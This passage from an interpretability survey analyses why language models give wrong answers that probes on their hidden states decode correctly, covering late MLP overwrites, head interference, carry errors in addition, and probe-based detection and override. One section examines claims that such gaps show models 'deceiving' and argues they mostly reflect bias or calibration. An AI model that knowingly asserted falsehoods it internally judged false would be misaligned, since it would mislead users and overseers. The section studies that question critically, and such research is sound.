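Only one model was trained per setting. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. The lag is greatest early in training and mostly disappears later, so it is more useful for explaining the errors of half-trained models than those of finished ones.

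### When a late layer writes a wrong answer

In the cases so far, the final hidden state contained the right answer, but the readout did not produce it. The error can also arise a few layers earlier. Each layer has attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both add their results to the residual stream, so either can change which token ranks highest.

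In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen2.5 models answered correctly. Yet a linear probe decoded the count in all five. For Llama-3.2-3B, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of variation in the count that it explains) was above 0.99 in the early and middle layers and still 0.93 at the last layer.

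Venkatesh then used the logit lens to find where the wrong number appeared. In the three failing models, it took the lead for the last time at 85–93% of the network's depth, and an MLP wrote it each time. In Llama-3.2-3B, an MLP at layer 22 first put 14 in the lead. Layer 24 changed the leading answer to 10, which was correct, but the MLP at layer 26 changed it back to 14.

Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly until an MLP overwrites it. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the probe was trained on only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15, and lists with more apples were also longer, so a probe that decoded the length of the prompt would do just as well. Second, when the list had nine apples and a banana, Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the length of the list.

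The number that the MLP replaces is also often wrong. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens returned 12 just before the decisive layer for every list length tested between 7 and 15. In the 3B model, it returned 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12. Replacing the output with the lens reading at that point would have corrected the 3B model's answer for ten apples, but it would have changed the 1B model's wrong answer of 8 to 12, which is also wrong.

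Removing the MLP's contribution gave mixed results. In the 1B model it never produced a right answer, and for eight apples it changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the layer 26 MLP's output with its average over lists of different words. The model then gave the right count for three of six list lengths and was off by one for the other three. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars was simpler, and each separator made the 3B model answer 10.

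*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models that count characters, with the last two layers doing the most to suppress the right answer and the final MLP alone removing about 7.5% of that answer's probability mass. The effect varied considerably across roughly 100 examples. Late layers also correct wrong answers, so a late change is not in itself a sign of damage.

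Finding a direction related to an error also does not show that the direction causes the error. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a 160-million-parameter model at a stage of training when it chose the right name less often than chance. One direction in the hidden state encoded whether a name had appeared before, which made it a plausible cause of the errors. But the direction had been helping the model choose correctly, since subtracting it lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered accuracy to 23.0%.

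### Right and wrong components add up

In other cases no single layer is responsible. Apart from the rescaling, the final hidden state is a sum of contributions from every attention head (one of the units that run in parallel within an attention step) and every MLP neuron. The difference between the scores of the right token and a wrong one is therefore also a sum. If the contributions toward the right token add up to $S$ and those toward the wrong token to $F$, then

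$$z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}} = S - F$$

and the model errs when $F > S$, however reliable some of the components in $S$ may be.

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied this in seven models of up to seven billion parameters. The models had to close the brackets in short pieces of code. After `print(str(str(454`, for example, the right continuation is three closing brackets, which the models represent as a single token. All seven could close one or two brackets, but GPT-2 XL was never right with three or four, and Llama 2 7B was right only 1% of the time with four.

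Applying the readout to each component separately shows which token that component favours. In CodeLlama 7B, one head out of 1,024 favoured the right token almost every time for all four bracket counts, while the full model averaged 96%. The other heads were much less general. Of the 34 that reached at least 70% accuracy on some bracket count, 27 did so on only one. A head that favours three brackets whatever the prompt would also reach 70% on only one count, so many of these heads may have a fixed preference, much like the offset in a yes-or-no answer.

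Rai and colleagues then multiplied the contributions of the most reliable heads by a factor $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 2. If this scaled all of $S$ and nothing else changed, the model would output the right token when $\alpha S > F$. With $\alpha = 2$, this would correct an error only if $S$ was already more than half of $F$. The actual effect is more complicated because a head's output also feeds into later layers.

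Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. The test used the same code templates as the data for choosing the heads, with only the numbers changed, and Rai and colleagues warn that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit. Arithmetic improved less. Pythia-6.9B went from 14.4% to 34.7% on multiplication, and Llama 3 8B went from 82.3% to only 84.3% on addition.

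### Why disagreement is not evidence of lying

Several early papers compared the gap between probes and outputs to deception, on the grounds that the model "knows" a statement is false and asserts it anyway. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked how often the evidence fitted that description. They took two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and compared the probability each gave to an answer with the probability from a linear probe on its final hidden state. They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

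- *Confabulation*: the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- *Heterogeneity*: the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.
- *"Deception"*: the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is confident and right. They kept the quotation marks because they did not claim that the model intended anything.

On two of the three datasets, "deception" was rare, and the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Probes were still more accurate on average. Liu, Casper and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to better calibration, meaning that answers a probe gave a 70% probability were closer to being right 70% of the time. The comparison also favours the probes because they had learned from many labelled examples, while the models had seen none for the task. After training on the same kind of examples, GPT2-XL beat the probe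 on two datasets and lost on one.

On a set of science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities was right 90.5% of the time. Combining the two would not have helped if the output contained nothing that the probe lacked, so the output must have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed.

CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, was the dataset with a substantial number of "deception" cases. GPT-J's output was right on 50.4% of the claims and the probe on 71.0%. A large offset would produce accuracy this close to chance. A model that confidently answered "true" to every claim would be confidently wrong on all the false ones, which a good probe would classify as false. *Cognitive Dissonance* does not test this explanation, but it says better prompts would probably change the results, especially on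 CREAK.

To lie, a speaker must also choose the false statement and, on most accounts, intend someone to believe it, so a decodable truth and a false output are not enough. Qwen3-0.6B's offset is a simpler explanation for its repeated YES answers. The offset doesn't seem to come from training the model to please people, because Villuri and colleagues found a similar bias in the base model, before any such training. The base model's margin averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero and had an AUROC of 0.91.

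The probe can also be wrong because it is uncertain near a boundary, as when a column sum almost produces a carry, or because it learned from bad labels. In other cases, it may detect only what is already visible in the output. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions in full, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. For the 4B model under the strictest labels, the AUROC was 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, an error visible in the text itself.

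### Matching the remedy to the cause

The size of a disagreement does not reveal its cause, but a few comparisons can narrow it down.

| Likely cause | What to look for | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Biased threshold | The margin ranks answers well, but the model nearly always gives the same one | Shift the threshold, or add worked examples to the prompt |
| No valid answer in the text | The model does better when restricted to the allowed answers | Restrict the output, or read the scores directly |
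| Readout misses the information | A probe at the answer position ranks well and the margin does not | Override the output with the probe's answer, or steer |
| Information stays at an earlier position | Probes work on earlier tokens but not at the answer position | Read the earlier tokens, or reword the prompt |
| Late layer writes a wrong answer | The leading token changes from right to wrong in the last layers | Change the format of the prompt, or intervene at that layer |
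| Wrong components outweigh right ones | Some heads are more reliable than the whole model | Boost those heads |
| Answer never computed | Neither the margin nor a probe does better than chance | Let the model reason at greater length, or use another tool |
| Probe error | On held-out disagreements, the output is right more often | Keep the output, or average the two |

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Checking the margin first makes sense because it requires only the scores of the possible answers, not access to hidden states. For Qwen3-0.6B, a new threshold recovered most of what the probe could. Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering also required no access to hidden states, and it raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

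## Catching and correcting addition errors with probes

Moving a threshold can correct a model that always answers YES, but it can't supply the right digit in a sum. Sun and colleagues mainly tried to detect addition errors, while Wen and colleagues tried to correct them.

### Decoding two digits from one hidden state

Sun and colleagues use one probe to predict the digit the model is about to write and another to predict the correct digit, and they flag an error when the two disagree. They tested this on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of three-digit numbers that sum to less than 1,000. Both probes read the hidden state at the equals sign and predict only the first digit of the answer.

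The first digit is enough here because almost every error affects it. The model made 3,329 errors on 319,972 sums, and the hundreds digit was wrong in 3,328 of them.

Errors this rare would hardly appear in a random sample, so Sun and colleagues built a set of 800 sums in which about half the model's answers were wrong, and kept 30% of it for testing. Both probes were over 90% accurate in the last layers. The probe for the true digit can't have achieved this by copying the model's output, which was wrong about half the time. Even if all the probe's mistakes were on sums the model got wrong, it would still have been right on about 80% of them.

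Sun and colleagues compared five detectors. Four use circular, logistic or neural-network probes to decode two digits, then compare the digits. The fifth is a single small neural network trained to predict directly whether the answer is right. Most of the detectors exceeded 90% accuracy, and the best reached 95.4%. Sun and colleagues used the single network in their later correction experiment because it performed best, so comparing two decoded digits seems to have no advantage over training a classifier on right and wrong answers.

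The 95.4% would look less impressive in ordinary use, where Gemma gets only about 1% of these sums wrong. Suppose a detector is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers. Out of 10,000 sums, it would flag about 99 of the 104 errors, but also 495 right answers, so only one flag in six would be a real error. That may be acceptable if the next step is to recompute the sum with a calculator, but replacing every flagged digit would do more harm than good.

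### Does the probe do the adding?

A probe for the true digit might add the two numbers itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. To test this, Sun and colleagues used small neural networks to decode the six operand digits at layer 5 of 26, with 88% to 100% accuracy for each digit. But probes could predict the first digit of the sum accurately only in much deeper layers. If access to the operands were enough for a probe to work out the answer, it should have succeeded at layer 5 too.

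This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but later layers may store the operands in a form that is easier to add. If the hidden state stores each number as a magnitude, a linear probe can compute the total, whereas a network that has to learn carrying from 560 training sums may fail even though it can decode every digit. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, which the model's readout doesn't fully decode. They don't claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

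### From bare sums to word problems

Sun and colleagues next tried the detectors on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They selected the problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit values, and had Gemma write each step as an equation in a fixed format. In one problem, the total weight of four lots of flour is 771 + 611 + 505 + 758 = 2,645 pounds, but Gemma answered 2,745.

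Detectors trained only on bare sums judged these steps with about 85% accuracy, almost as well as detectors trained on the steps themselves, so they had learned more than the quirks of the original prompt. The fixed format still made the task easier, because the probe always reads an equals sign just before a number. When Gemma reasoned in free-form bullet points, the best detector's accuracy was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. On bare sums, results were similar for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and for Gemma on a mixture of addition and subtraction.

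### Asking for a second attempt

When the detector flagged a step in a word problem, Sun and colleagues appended "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and repeated the equation up to the equals sign. The model then computed the result again.

The detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right steps unchanged. With stronger wording, beginning "That's definitely wrong", it corrected 16 and changed one right step to a wrong one. With a message that included a promise to work through the sum step by step, it corrected only 11.

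The 11.8% excludes errors the detector missed. Sun and colleagues describe the 685 steps as roughly balanced between right and wrong. If about 340 were wrong, the detector missed nearly half of them, and re-prompting corrected only about 6% of all the wrong steps.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found that smaller models compute arithmetic results and check them in structurally separate ways, which may be why they struggle to notice even simple errors. This is a reason to use an external detector, but it doesn't explain why most second attempts failed, since the model no longer had to notice the error. Perhaps the model mostly repeated the same calculation and made the same mistake.

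### Splitting a digit into a column sum and a carry

Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a harder task, adding three ten-digit numbers, and examined the final hidden state before every digit of the answer. They treated the right digit as the product of two simpler quantities. The *raw sum* $r_p$ is the total of the operands' digits in column $p$. The *carry potential* $\Phi_p$ is the value of everything to the right, measured in units of the current column:

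$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}, \qquad s_p = \big(r_p + \lfloor \Phi_p \rfloor\big) \bmod 10$$

Here $r_{p+j}$ is the raw sum $j$ columns to the right, and rounding $\Phi_p$ down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the units add up to 11, so the tens digit has a carry potential of 1.1. The tens digit's raw sum is 14. The hundreds digit has a raw sum of 5 and a carry potential of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 6.

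Both carries are 1, but the carry potential also shows how close each was to being different. The carry changes at whole numbers, so at 1.1 the tens digit only just receives its carry, while 1.51 is about as far from a change as possible.

Qwen3-4B's hidden states seem to reflect carry potential. When Wen and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the final hidden states, states with the same raw sum formed a path from one digit's cluster to the next, ordered by carry potential. Most errors lay between clusters. The same ordering appeared when they measured distances in the original 2,560-dimensional space.

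They also pushed hidden states along one of these paths. Two wrong digits near a boundary flipped after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3, while two correct digits farther away needed about 0.5. These are only four examples. The push came after the last layer, so it was almost certain to change the output, as in Ding and Zhang's experiments.

### A model of carry errors

Wen and colleagues propose that the language model estimates the carry potential with some random error and then rounds down:

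$$\hat c = \lfloor \Phi + \epsilon \rfloor, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Let $f$ be the fractional part of $\Phi$. The model loses a carry if $\epsilon$ is less than $-f$, and it adds a false carry if $\epsilon$ is at least $1-f$. The chance of an error is therefore

$$P(\text{error} \mid \Phi) = Q\!\left(\frac{f}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-f}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Fitting this curve to Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors gave $\sigma \approx 0.05$. With that value, the error rate is practically zero at a carry potential of 1.5, 2.3% at 1.1, 16% at 1.05 and nearly 50% just above 1.

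The observed error rates also peak near whole numbers and drop between them. The curve explains 80% of their variation, compared with about 70% for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted noise rises to 0.12 with four addends and 0.25 with five.

The formula predicts where errors occur better than how many there are. With random addends, $f$ is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average error rate should be

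$$\int_0^1 P(\text{error})\,df \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.8\,\sigma = 4\%$$

Ten digits of an 11-digit answer depend on a carry, so carry errors should make at most about 40% of answers wrong, but Qwen3-4B got 71.9% wrong. The fit excludes errors where a digit is off by more than one, but 93% of errors were off by one at the only position for which Wen and colleagues give a breakdown. Noise of this size seems to leave a large share of the errors unexplained.

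In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) offer a rival explanation, that models determine the carry by looking only one column to the right. With two addends, this works unless that column adds up to 9, and the rule would get the first digit of the answer right 97% of the time. With four addends, the rate drops to 88%, because carries can be larger and one column is less often enough to determine them. This explanation also predicts errors near whole-number carry potentials, where one column may not be enough.

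The two explanations differ on 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, where Qwen3-4B wrote a 9 instead of an 8. The digits in the next column, 6, 0 and 1, add up to 7. With three addends, the carry into that column is at most 2, so its total can't reach 10, and a model that looked at that column alone would have written the right digit. The noise formula allows this error, but the carry potential is 0.899, which makes the chance only about 2%. One example isn't enough to decide between the explanations. Sorting all of Qwen3-4B's errors by whether the next column determines the carry would be a much better test.

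Larger models make carry errors too. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. They called an error a "close carry" when the first wrong digit was off by one and the column to its right, including any carry it received, should have added up to 9 or 10. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the carry potential was within 0.1 of the threshold. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries.

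Most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead looked as if the model had shifted one number a few places left or right before adding. Checking the carry wouldn't help, because the model would be adding the wrong digits in every column. GPT-5 also splits numbers into groups of three digits, so a token doesn't correspond to a single column. Bie and colleagues studied only the outputs, and it is unknown whether probes could recover the right digits inside these models.

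### The check and its tolerance

Wen and colleagues' check uses two small neural networks that read the final hidden state. One predicts the last digit of the raw sum, $\hat r$, and the other estimates the carry potential, $\hat\Phi$. Because the estimate is noisy, the check accepts every carry within a tolerance $\delta$ of it:

$$\mathcal{K}(\delta) = \big\{ \lfloor \phi \rfloor : \hat\Phi - \delta \le \phi \le \hat\Phi + \delta \big\}$$

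The emitted digit passes if it equals $(\hat r + c) \bmod 10$ for some carry $c$ in this set. Otherwise, the program replaces it with $(\hat r + \lfloor \hat\Phi \rfloor) \bmod 10$.

If both networks are accurate on the tens digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the earlier example, then $\hat r = 4$ and $\hat\Phi = 1.1$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the interval runs from 1.0 to 1.2. Every value in it rounds down to 1, so the carry must be 1 and only 5 passes the check. If the model had lost the carry and written 4, the program would change the 4 to a 5. The correction only just works here, because with an estimate of 1.09 the interval would begin at 0.99, a carry of 0 would become plausible, and the wrong 4 would pass.

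Now suppose the estimate is 0.95. The interval runs from 0.85 to 1.05, so carries of 0 and 1 are both plausible. The digits 4 and 5 therefore both pass, and the check leaves either one unchanged. With $\delta = 0$, only 4 would pass, and the program would overwrite a correct 5.

So the tolerance keeps the check from flagging correct digits near a threshold, but it also makes the check miss wrong ones. This is a problem because carry errors concentrate near the thresholds. According to the noise formula, about 98% of them occur when the carry potential is within 0.1 of a whole number. If the network estimated the carry potential perfectly, a check with $\delta = 0.1$ would miss nearly all carry errors, while one with $\delta = 0$ would catch them all.

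### How much the check corrected

Wen and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 held-out problems and compared it with re-prompting, steering and replacement. In replacement, another small neural network predicts the correct digit directly and overrides whatever the model writes. The table gives the percentage of correct digits, then the percentage of fully correct answers.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, 10-digit addends | Gemma-3-4B, 10-digit addends | Qwen3-8B, 12-digit addends |
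|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 86.26 / 28.1 | 72.86 / 31.7 | 93.29 / 56.3 |
| Re-prompting | 79.90 / 26.1 | 71.41 / 32.1 | 88.06 / 53.6 |
| Steering | 88.27 / 28.2 | 82.10 / 30.1 | 94.70 / 57.7 |
| Replacement | 89.13 / 30.0 | 84.99 / 37.8 | 95.47 / 64.4 |
| Check, $\delta = 0$ | 87.27 / 23.2 | 85.86 / 34.7 | 91.87 / 43.9 |
| Check, $\delta = 0.05$ | 88.87 / 29.0 | 85.98 / 37.3 | 93.78 / 53.5 |
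| Check, $\delta = 0.1$ | 89.56 / 32.4 | 84.92 / 35.8 | 94.62 / 57.1 |

On Qwen3-4B, the check with a tolerance of $\delta = 0.1$ did best on both measures, raising the number of fully correct answers from 281 to 324 out of 1,000. In a finer search, $\delta = 0.12$ did best, with 330 correct answers, but the search seems to have used the test problems, so this value may be overfitted to them.

With $\delta = 0$, digit accuracy on Qwen3-4B rose by one percentage point, but whole-answer accuracy fell by almost five. The check corrected 44.39% of wrong digits but made 5.93% of right digits wrong. An answer is right only if every digit is right. If the new errors fell at random, about half of the originally right 11-digit answers would contain at least one. Many corrections would still leave the answer wrong because it contained another error. With $\delta = 0.1$, the check corrected only 30.46%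 of wrong digits but made only 1.87% of right digits wrong.

Correcting one digit can also prevent later errors. After Qwen3-4B wrote the false 9 in the 12-digit example, its next three digits were 000 instead of 899, as if the false carry had been real. On Gemma-3-4B, replacement corrected 34.05% of wrong digits and preserved 97.32% of right ones. These rates alone would raise digit accuracy from 72.86% to about 80%, but accuracy reached 84.99%. The extra gain probably came from later digits that the model would otherwise have got wrong.

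Wen and colleagues also report that the check fixed 108 of 705 errors (15%) in the fifth digit of Qwen3-4B's answers. They conclude that it mainly targets carry errors, because 96 of the 108 (88.9%) were off by one. But off-by-one errors made up an even larger share of all errors at that position (657 of 705, or 93.2%). The check fixed 96 of these 657 (14.6%) and 12 of the 48 others (25%), so it was less effective on the errors it was designed for. This is likely because the tolerance often lets an emitted digit pass when it is off by one near a threshold.

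### Does internal consistency do the correcting?

Wen and colleagues take these corrections as evidence that the model retains the right information even when it writes a wrong digit. They contrast their check, which they say relies on the model's "own internal coherence", with replacement, which relies on external supervision. The results don't support such a sharp contrast.

The true raw sum and the true carry potential together determine the correct digit, so the check uses at least as much outside information as the replacement network does.

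When $\delta = 0$, the program keeps the emitted digit if it equals $(\hat r + \lfloor\hat\Phi\rfloor) \bmod 10$ and otherwise substitutes that value, so the final digit doesn't depend on the model's output. The check is then equivalent to replacing every output digit using two networks instead of one, and on Qwen3-4B it did worse than the single network (87.27% against 89.13%).

On Qwen3-4B, the check outperforms replacement only with a tolerance, which keeps the model's digit in doubtful cases. The replacement network had no such tolerance. A fairer comparison would use the replacement network's digit only when that network's confidence exceeds a threshold.

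The advantage is also small, at 0.43 percentage points of digit accuracy on Qwen3-4B. Wen and colleagues report two figures for the $\delta = 0$ check, 87.27% and 86.7%, without explaining the difference, which is larger than the advantage. On Qwen3-8B, replacement beat every version of the check and got 64.4% of answers fully right, compared with 57.1% for the best version. On Gemma-3-4B, the check did better on digits and replacement did slightly better on whole answers.

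An experiment in which Wen and colleagues supplied one of the two quantities shows more about what the hidden state contains. With $\delta = 0$ on Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Source of raw sum and carry | Digits right | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the networks | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| Raw sum from the network, true carry | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
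| True raw sum, carry from the network | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Supplying the true carry helped most, so the carry estimate is the main bottleneck. But both networks are much less reliable on the digits that need correcting. With the true carry supplied, the final digit is right exactly when the sum network decodes the raw sum correctly. That network therefore decoded 99.0% of raw sums where the model's digit was right and only 69.3% where it was wrong. The carry network's accuracy likewise dropped from 94.6% to 65.4%. Wen and colleagues take the 96.0% to mean that the model's column sums remain highly robust even when its output is wrong, but the 69.3% counts against that reading.

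The noise model gives a reason to expect this. If the model rounds a noisy estimate of the carry potential, and the hidden state contains only that estimate, a probe will return the same noisy value and agree with the wrong digit. A probe can correct the error only if the hidden state also contains better information. The carry network was right on about two-thirds of the model's errors, so the hidden state often seems to contain such information. It may be a better estimate that the model failed to use, or the operands' digits, from which the network calculates the carry itself.

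Unlike Sun and colleagues, Wen and colleagues have no operand control to distinguish these possibilities. Their probes could hardly decode the digits before layer 24 of 36, which suggests that the model completes its own calculation around that point. But the operands may not have reached the probed position until then. This is plausible because decoding of the carry improved most sharply in the outputs of the attention blocks, which bring in information from other positions.

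The probes may have learned less about errors because their training data contained fewer of them. In Sun and colleagues' balanced set, the probe for the true digit was right on at least about 80% of the model's errors, whereas Wen and colleagues' replacement network corrected 31.73%. Wen and colleagues' sums are longer and harder, which may account for much of the difference. But a network trained on Qwen3-4B's ordinary mix of digits can be 86% accurate by copying the model's output, so learning to correct errors improves its accuracy less than it would on a balanced set. Training it on a set with more errors would test this explanation, although it might then overwrite more correct digits.

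### Conflicting results on re-prompting

Re-prompting looked safe in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but Wen and colleagues found that it lowered digit accuracy on all three models they tested. The results conflict partly because the two groups calculate their rates differently. Sun and colleagues count only flagged steps, so their correction rate is based on 178 errors and their preservation rate on 22 false alarms. Wen and colleagues count all wrong digits and all correct digits, whether or not the detector flagged them.

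The difference matters most for preservation. Replacement preserved 97.65% of Qwen3-4B's correct digits because it left most of them alone. Its preservation rate would be zero if calculated over false alarms only, because replacing a correct digit with a different one always makes it wrong. Sun and colleagues' perfect preservation rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only 22 falsely flagged steps. Even if re-prompting had a 10% chance of spoiling each one, all 22 would stay correct about one time in ten.

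The tasks also differed, since Gemma 2 2B had to redo a whole sum of two numbers, while the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment had to regenerate one digit in the middle of a long answer. On Gemma-3-4B, re-prompting corrected 17.57% of the wrong digits but made 8.67% of the right ones wrong, and there were far more right digits to begin with. On Qwen3-8B, it corrected 8.43% of the wrong digits and made 6.21% of the right ones wrong. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's stored vectors keep the original error in place and that the extra text adds noise, but they did not test these explanations separately.

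The paper's figures for Qwen3-4B are also inconsistent. Re-prompting reportedly preserved 99.98% of correct digits, which would keep digit accuracy at 86.2% or higher, but the reported accuracy is 79.90%. For the other two models, the correction and preservation rates reproduce the reported accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points. Either one of the Qwen3-4B figures is wrong, or re-prompting introduced errors in later digits in a way the two rates don't capture.

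## When overriding the output raises accuracy

With no tolerance, the addition check corrected a much larger share of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits than the share of right digits it made wrong. It still barely raised digit accuracy, because the model had many more right digits than wrong ones. With the same two rates, the check would have helped a less accurate model more and made a more accurate one worse.

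### The break-even condition

Let $a$ be the model's original accuracy, $p$ the preservation rate and $c$ the correction rate. After an override, the right outputs are the ones that were right and stayed right, plus the ones that were wrong and became right:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a\,p + (1-a)\,c$$

This exceeds $a$ when $(1-a)\,c > a\,(1-p)$, or

$$\frac{c}{1-p} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Overriding a model's output raises accuracy when the share of wrong outputs it fixes, divided by the share of right outputs it spoils, is greater than the number of right outputs for every wrong one. If the model is right half the time, the share fixed only has to be larger than the share spoiled. At 90% accuracy it has to be more than 9 times as large, and at 99% more than 99 times.

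For Qwen3-4B on ten-digit addends, the bar is 0.8626/0.1374, or about 6.3. The rates that Wen and colleagues report for their check give:

| | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits corrected, $c$ | 44.39% | 30.46% |
| Right digits spoiled, $1-p$ | 5.93% | 1.87% |
| Ratio $c/(1-p)$ | 7.5 | 16.3 |
| New accuracy according to the formula | 87.2% | 88.8% |
| New accuracy as reported | 87.27% | 89.56% |
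| Formula with the same rates, starting from 95% | 91.6% | 94.7% |

With the tolerance, the check corrects fewer digits, but the ratio more than doubles. Both versions exceed the ratio of 6.3 needed to raise accuracy. If the original accuracy were 95%, the ratio would have to exceed 19, and both versions would lower accuracy.

The last row holds only if the rates stay the same as the model improves, and they may not. Qwen3-8B started at 93.29% accuracy on 12-digit addends, so the ratio had to exceed 13.9 for the check to raise accuracy. With $\delta = 0.1$, the check preserved 99.33% of the model's correct digits, and the ratio was about 39. Using a check on a new model requires measuring both rates again.

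The formula reproduces the reported accuracy at $\delta = 0$ but underestimates it by 0.7 percentage points at $\delta = 0.1$. Wen and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the formula treats each output separately, whereas the digits of a sum depend on the digits before them. The formula can also overestimate accuracy. On Qwen3-8B with $\delta = 0$, the ratio of 14.2 is just above the minimum at which an override should raise accuracy, and the formula predicts 93.4%, but the reported accuracy fell to 91.87%. A ratio barely above the minimum is therefore weak evidence that an override will help.

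Whether overriding raises accuracy also depends on what counts as one output. Qwen3-4B got only 28.1% of whole answers right, so the threshold for whole answers was 0.39. The check with $\delta = 0$ still fell below it, because one bad replacement is enough to make a whole answer wrong.

When a model is accurate, even a good detector can fall short of the ratio needed for overriding to raise accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B's three-digit sums, the required ratio is about 95, but a detector that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers has a ratio of at most 19.

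### Where the changed outputs end up

An override can also replace a wrong digit with a different wrong digit, which neither rate shows. Wen and colleagues report the share of digits that each method changed, so it is possible to work out how often this happened. For every 10,000 digits that Qwen3-4B wrote, the changes were roughly:

| | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 610 | 419 |
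| Right to wrong | 512 | 161 |
| Wrong to a different wrong digit | 118 | 66 |
| All changes | 1,240 | 646 |

With no tolerance, slightly fewer than half of the digits the check wrote were right. The check still raised accuracy, because the model's own digits in those places were right only 41% of the time.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) counts changes in this way for a different task, in which a model has to choose between calling an external tool, answering directly, asking for clarification and declining. Li and Li train a linear probe to recognise particular kinds of wrong choice, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined, and steer the model only when the probe fires. On Qwen3-8B, the probe fired on 82.8% of the errors of that kind. The model abandoned the wrong choice in 59.8% of them but made the right one in only 43.7%, so about a quarter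 of the abandoned choices were replaced by a different wrong one.

On Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, steering corrected 107 wrong decisions and spoiled 52 right ones, a net gain of 55. The probe had fired on only 93 decisions that were initially right, so steering spoiled more than half of the right decisions it was applied to. As with re-prompting, the preservation rate is much higher when calculated over all right decisions. The formula for overall accuracy uses that rate, but someone deciding whether to trust an individual change needs the rate for the decisions the method was applied to.

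### What agreement proves

When the internal reading and the output agree, the check leaves the output unchanged. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the output is correct if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two readers choose among $K$ answers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. They err independently, and when one is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the $K-1$ wrong answers. They are both right with probability $p_1p_2$. They are both wrong with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, and in one such case out of $K-1$ they give the same wrong answer. So

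$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + \dfrac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{K-1}}$$

If the model's output and the answer read from its internal representations share every error, they always agree, so their agreement does not make the model's answer any more likely to be right.

When $\delta = 0$ in the addition check, the final digit is always the internal reading, so the reading is right about 87.2% of the time, against 86.3% for the model. With ten possible digits, a digit on which the two agree would be right 99.7% of the time if their errors were independent and about 86% of the time if their errors were entirely shared.

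According to the published rates, the model and the reading agreed on about 8,760 of every 10,000 digits, and about 8,115 of those (92.6%) were right. Counting only the digits where they agreed roughly halved the error rate, from 13.7% to 7.4%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 0.3%.

Part of the shortfall could come from assuming that all wrong digits are equally likely. Most of Qwen3-4B's errors are off by one, so two readers that are both wrong will often give the same digit by chance. This can't explain the whole shortfall, because even if there were only one plausible wrong digit ($K = 2$), independent errors would still make agreed digits right 97.7% of the time.

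The rest must come from the model and the reading making errors on the same digits. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 175 digits in 10,000. Both were wrong on about 764, and on 84% of those they gave the same wrong digit.

### Why a probe on the final hidden state is not independent

The readout and the probe both take only the final hidden state as input. The probe can catch an error that the readout introduces, but if an earlier layer lost a carry and no trace of it remains in that state, neither can recover it. A probe that learns to copy the model's output also copies its errors.

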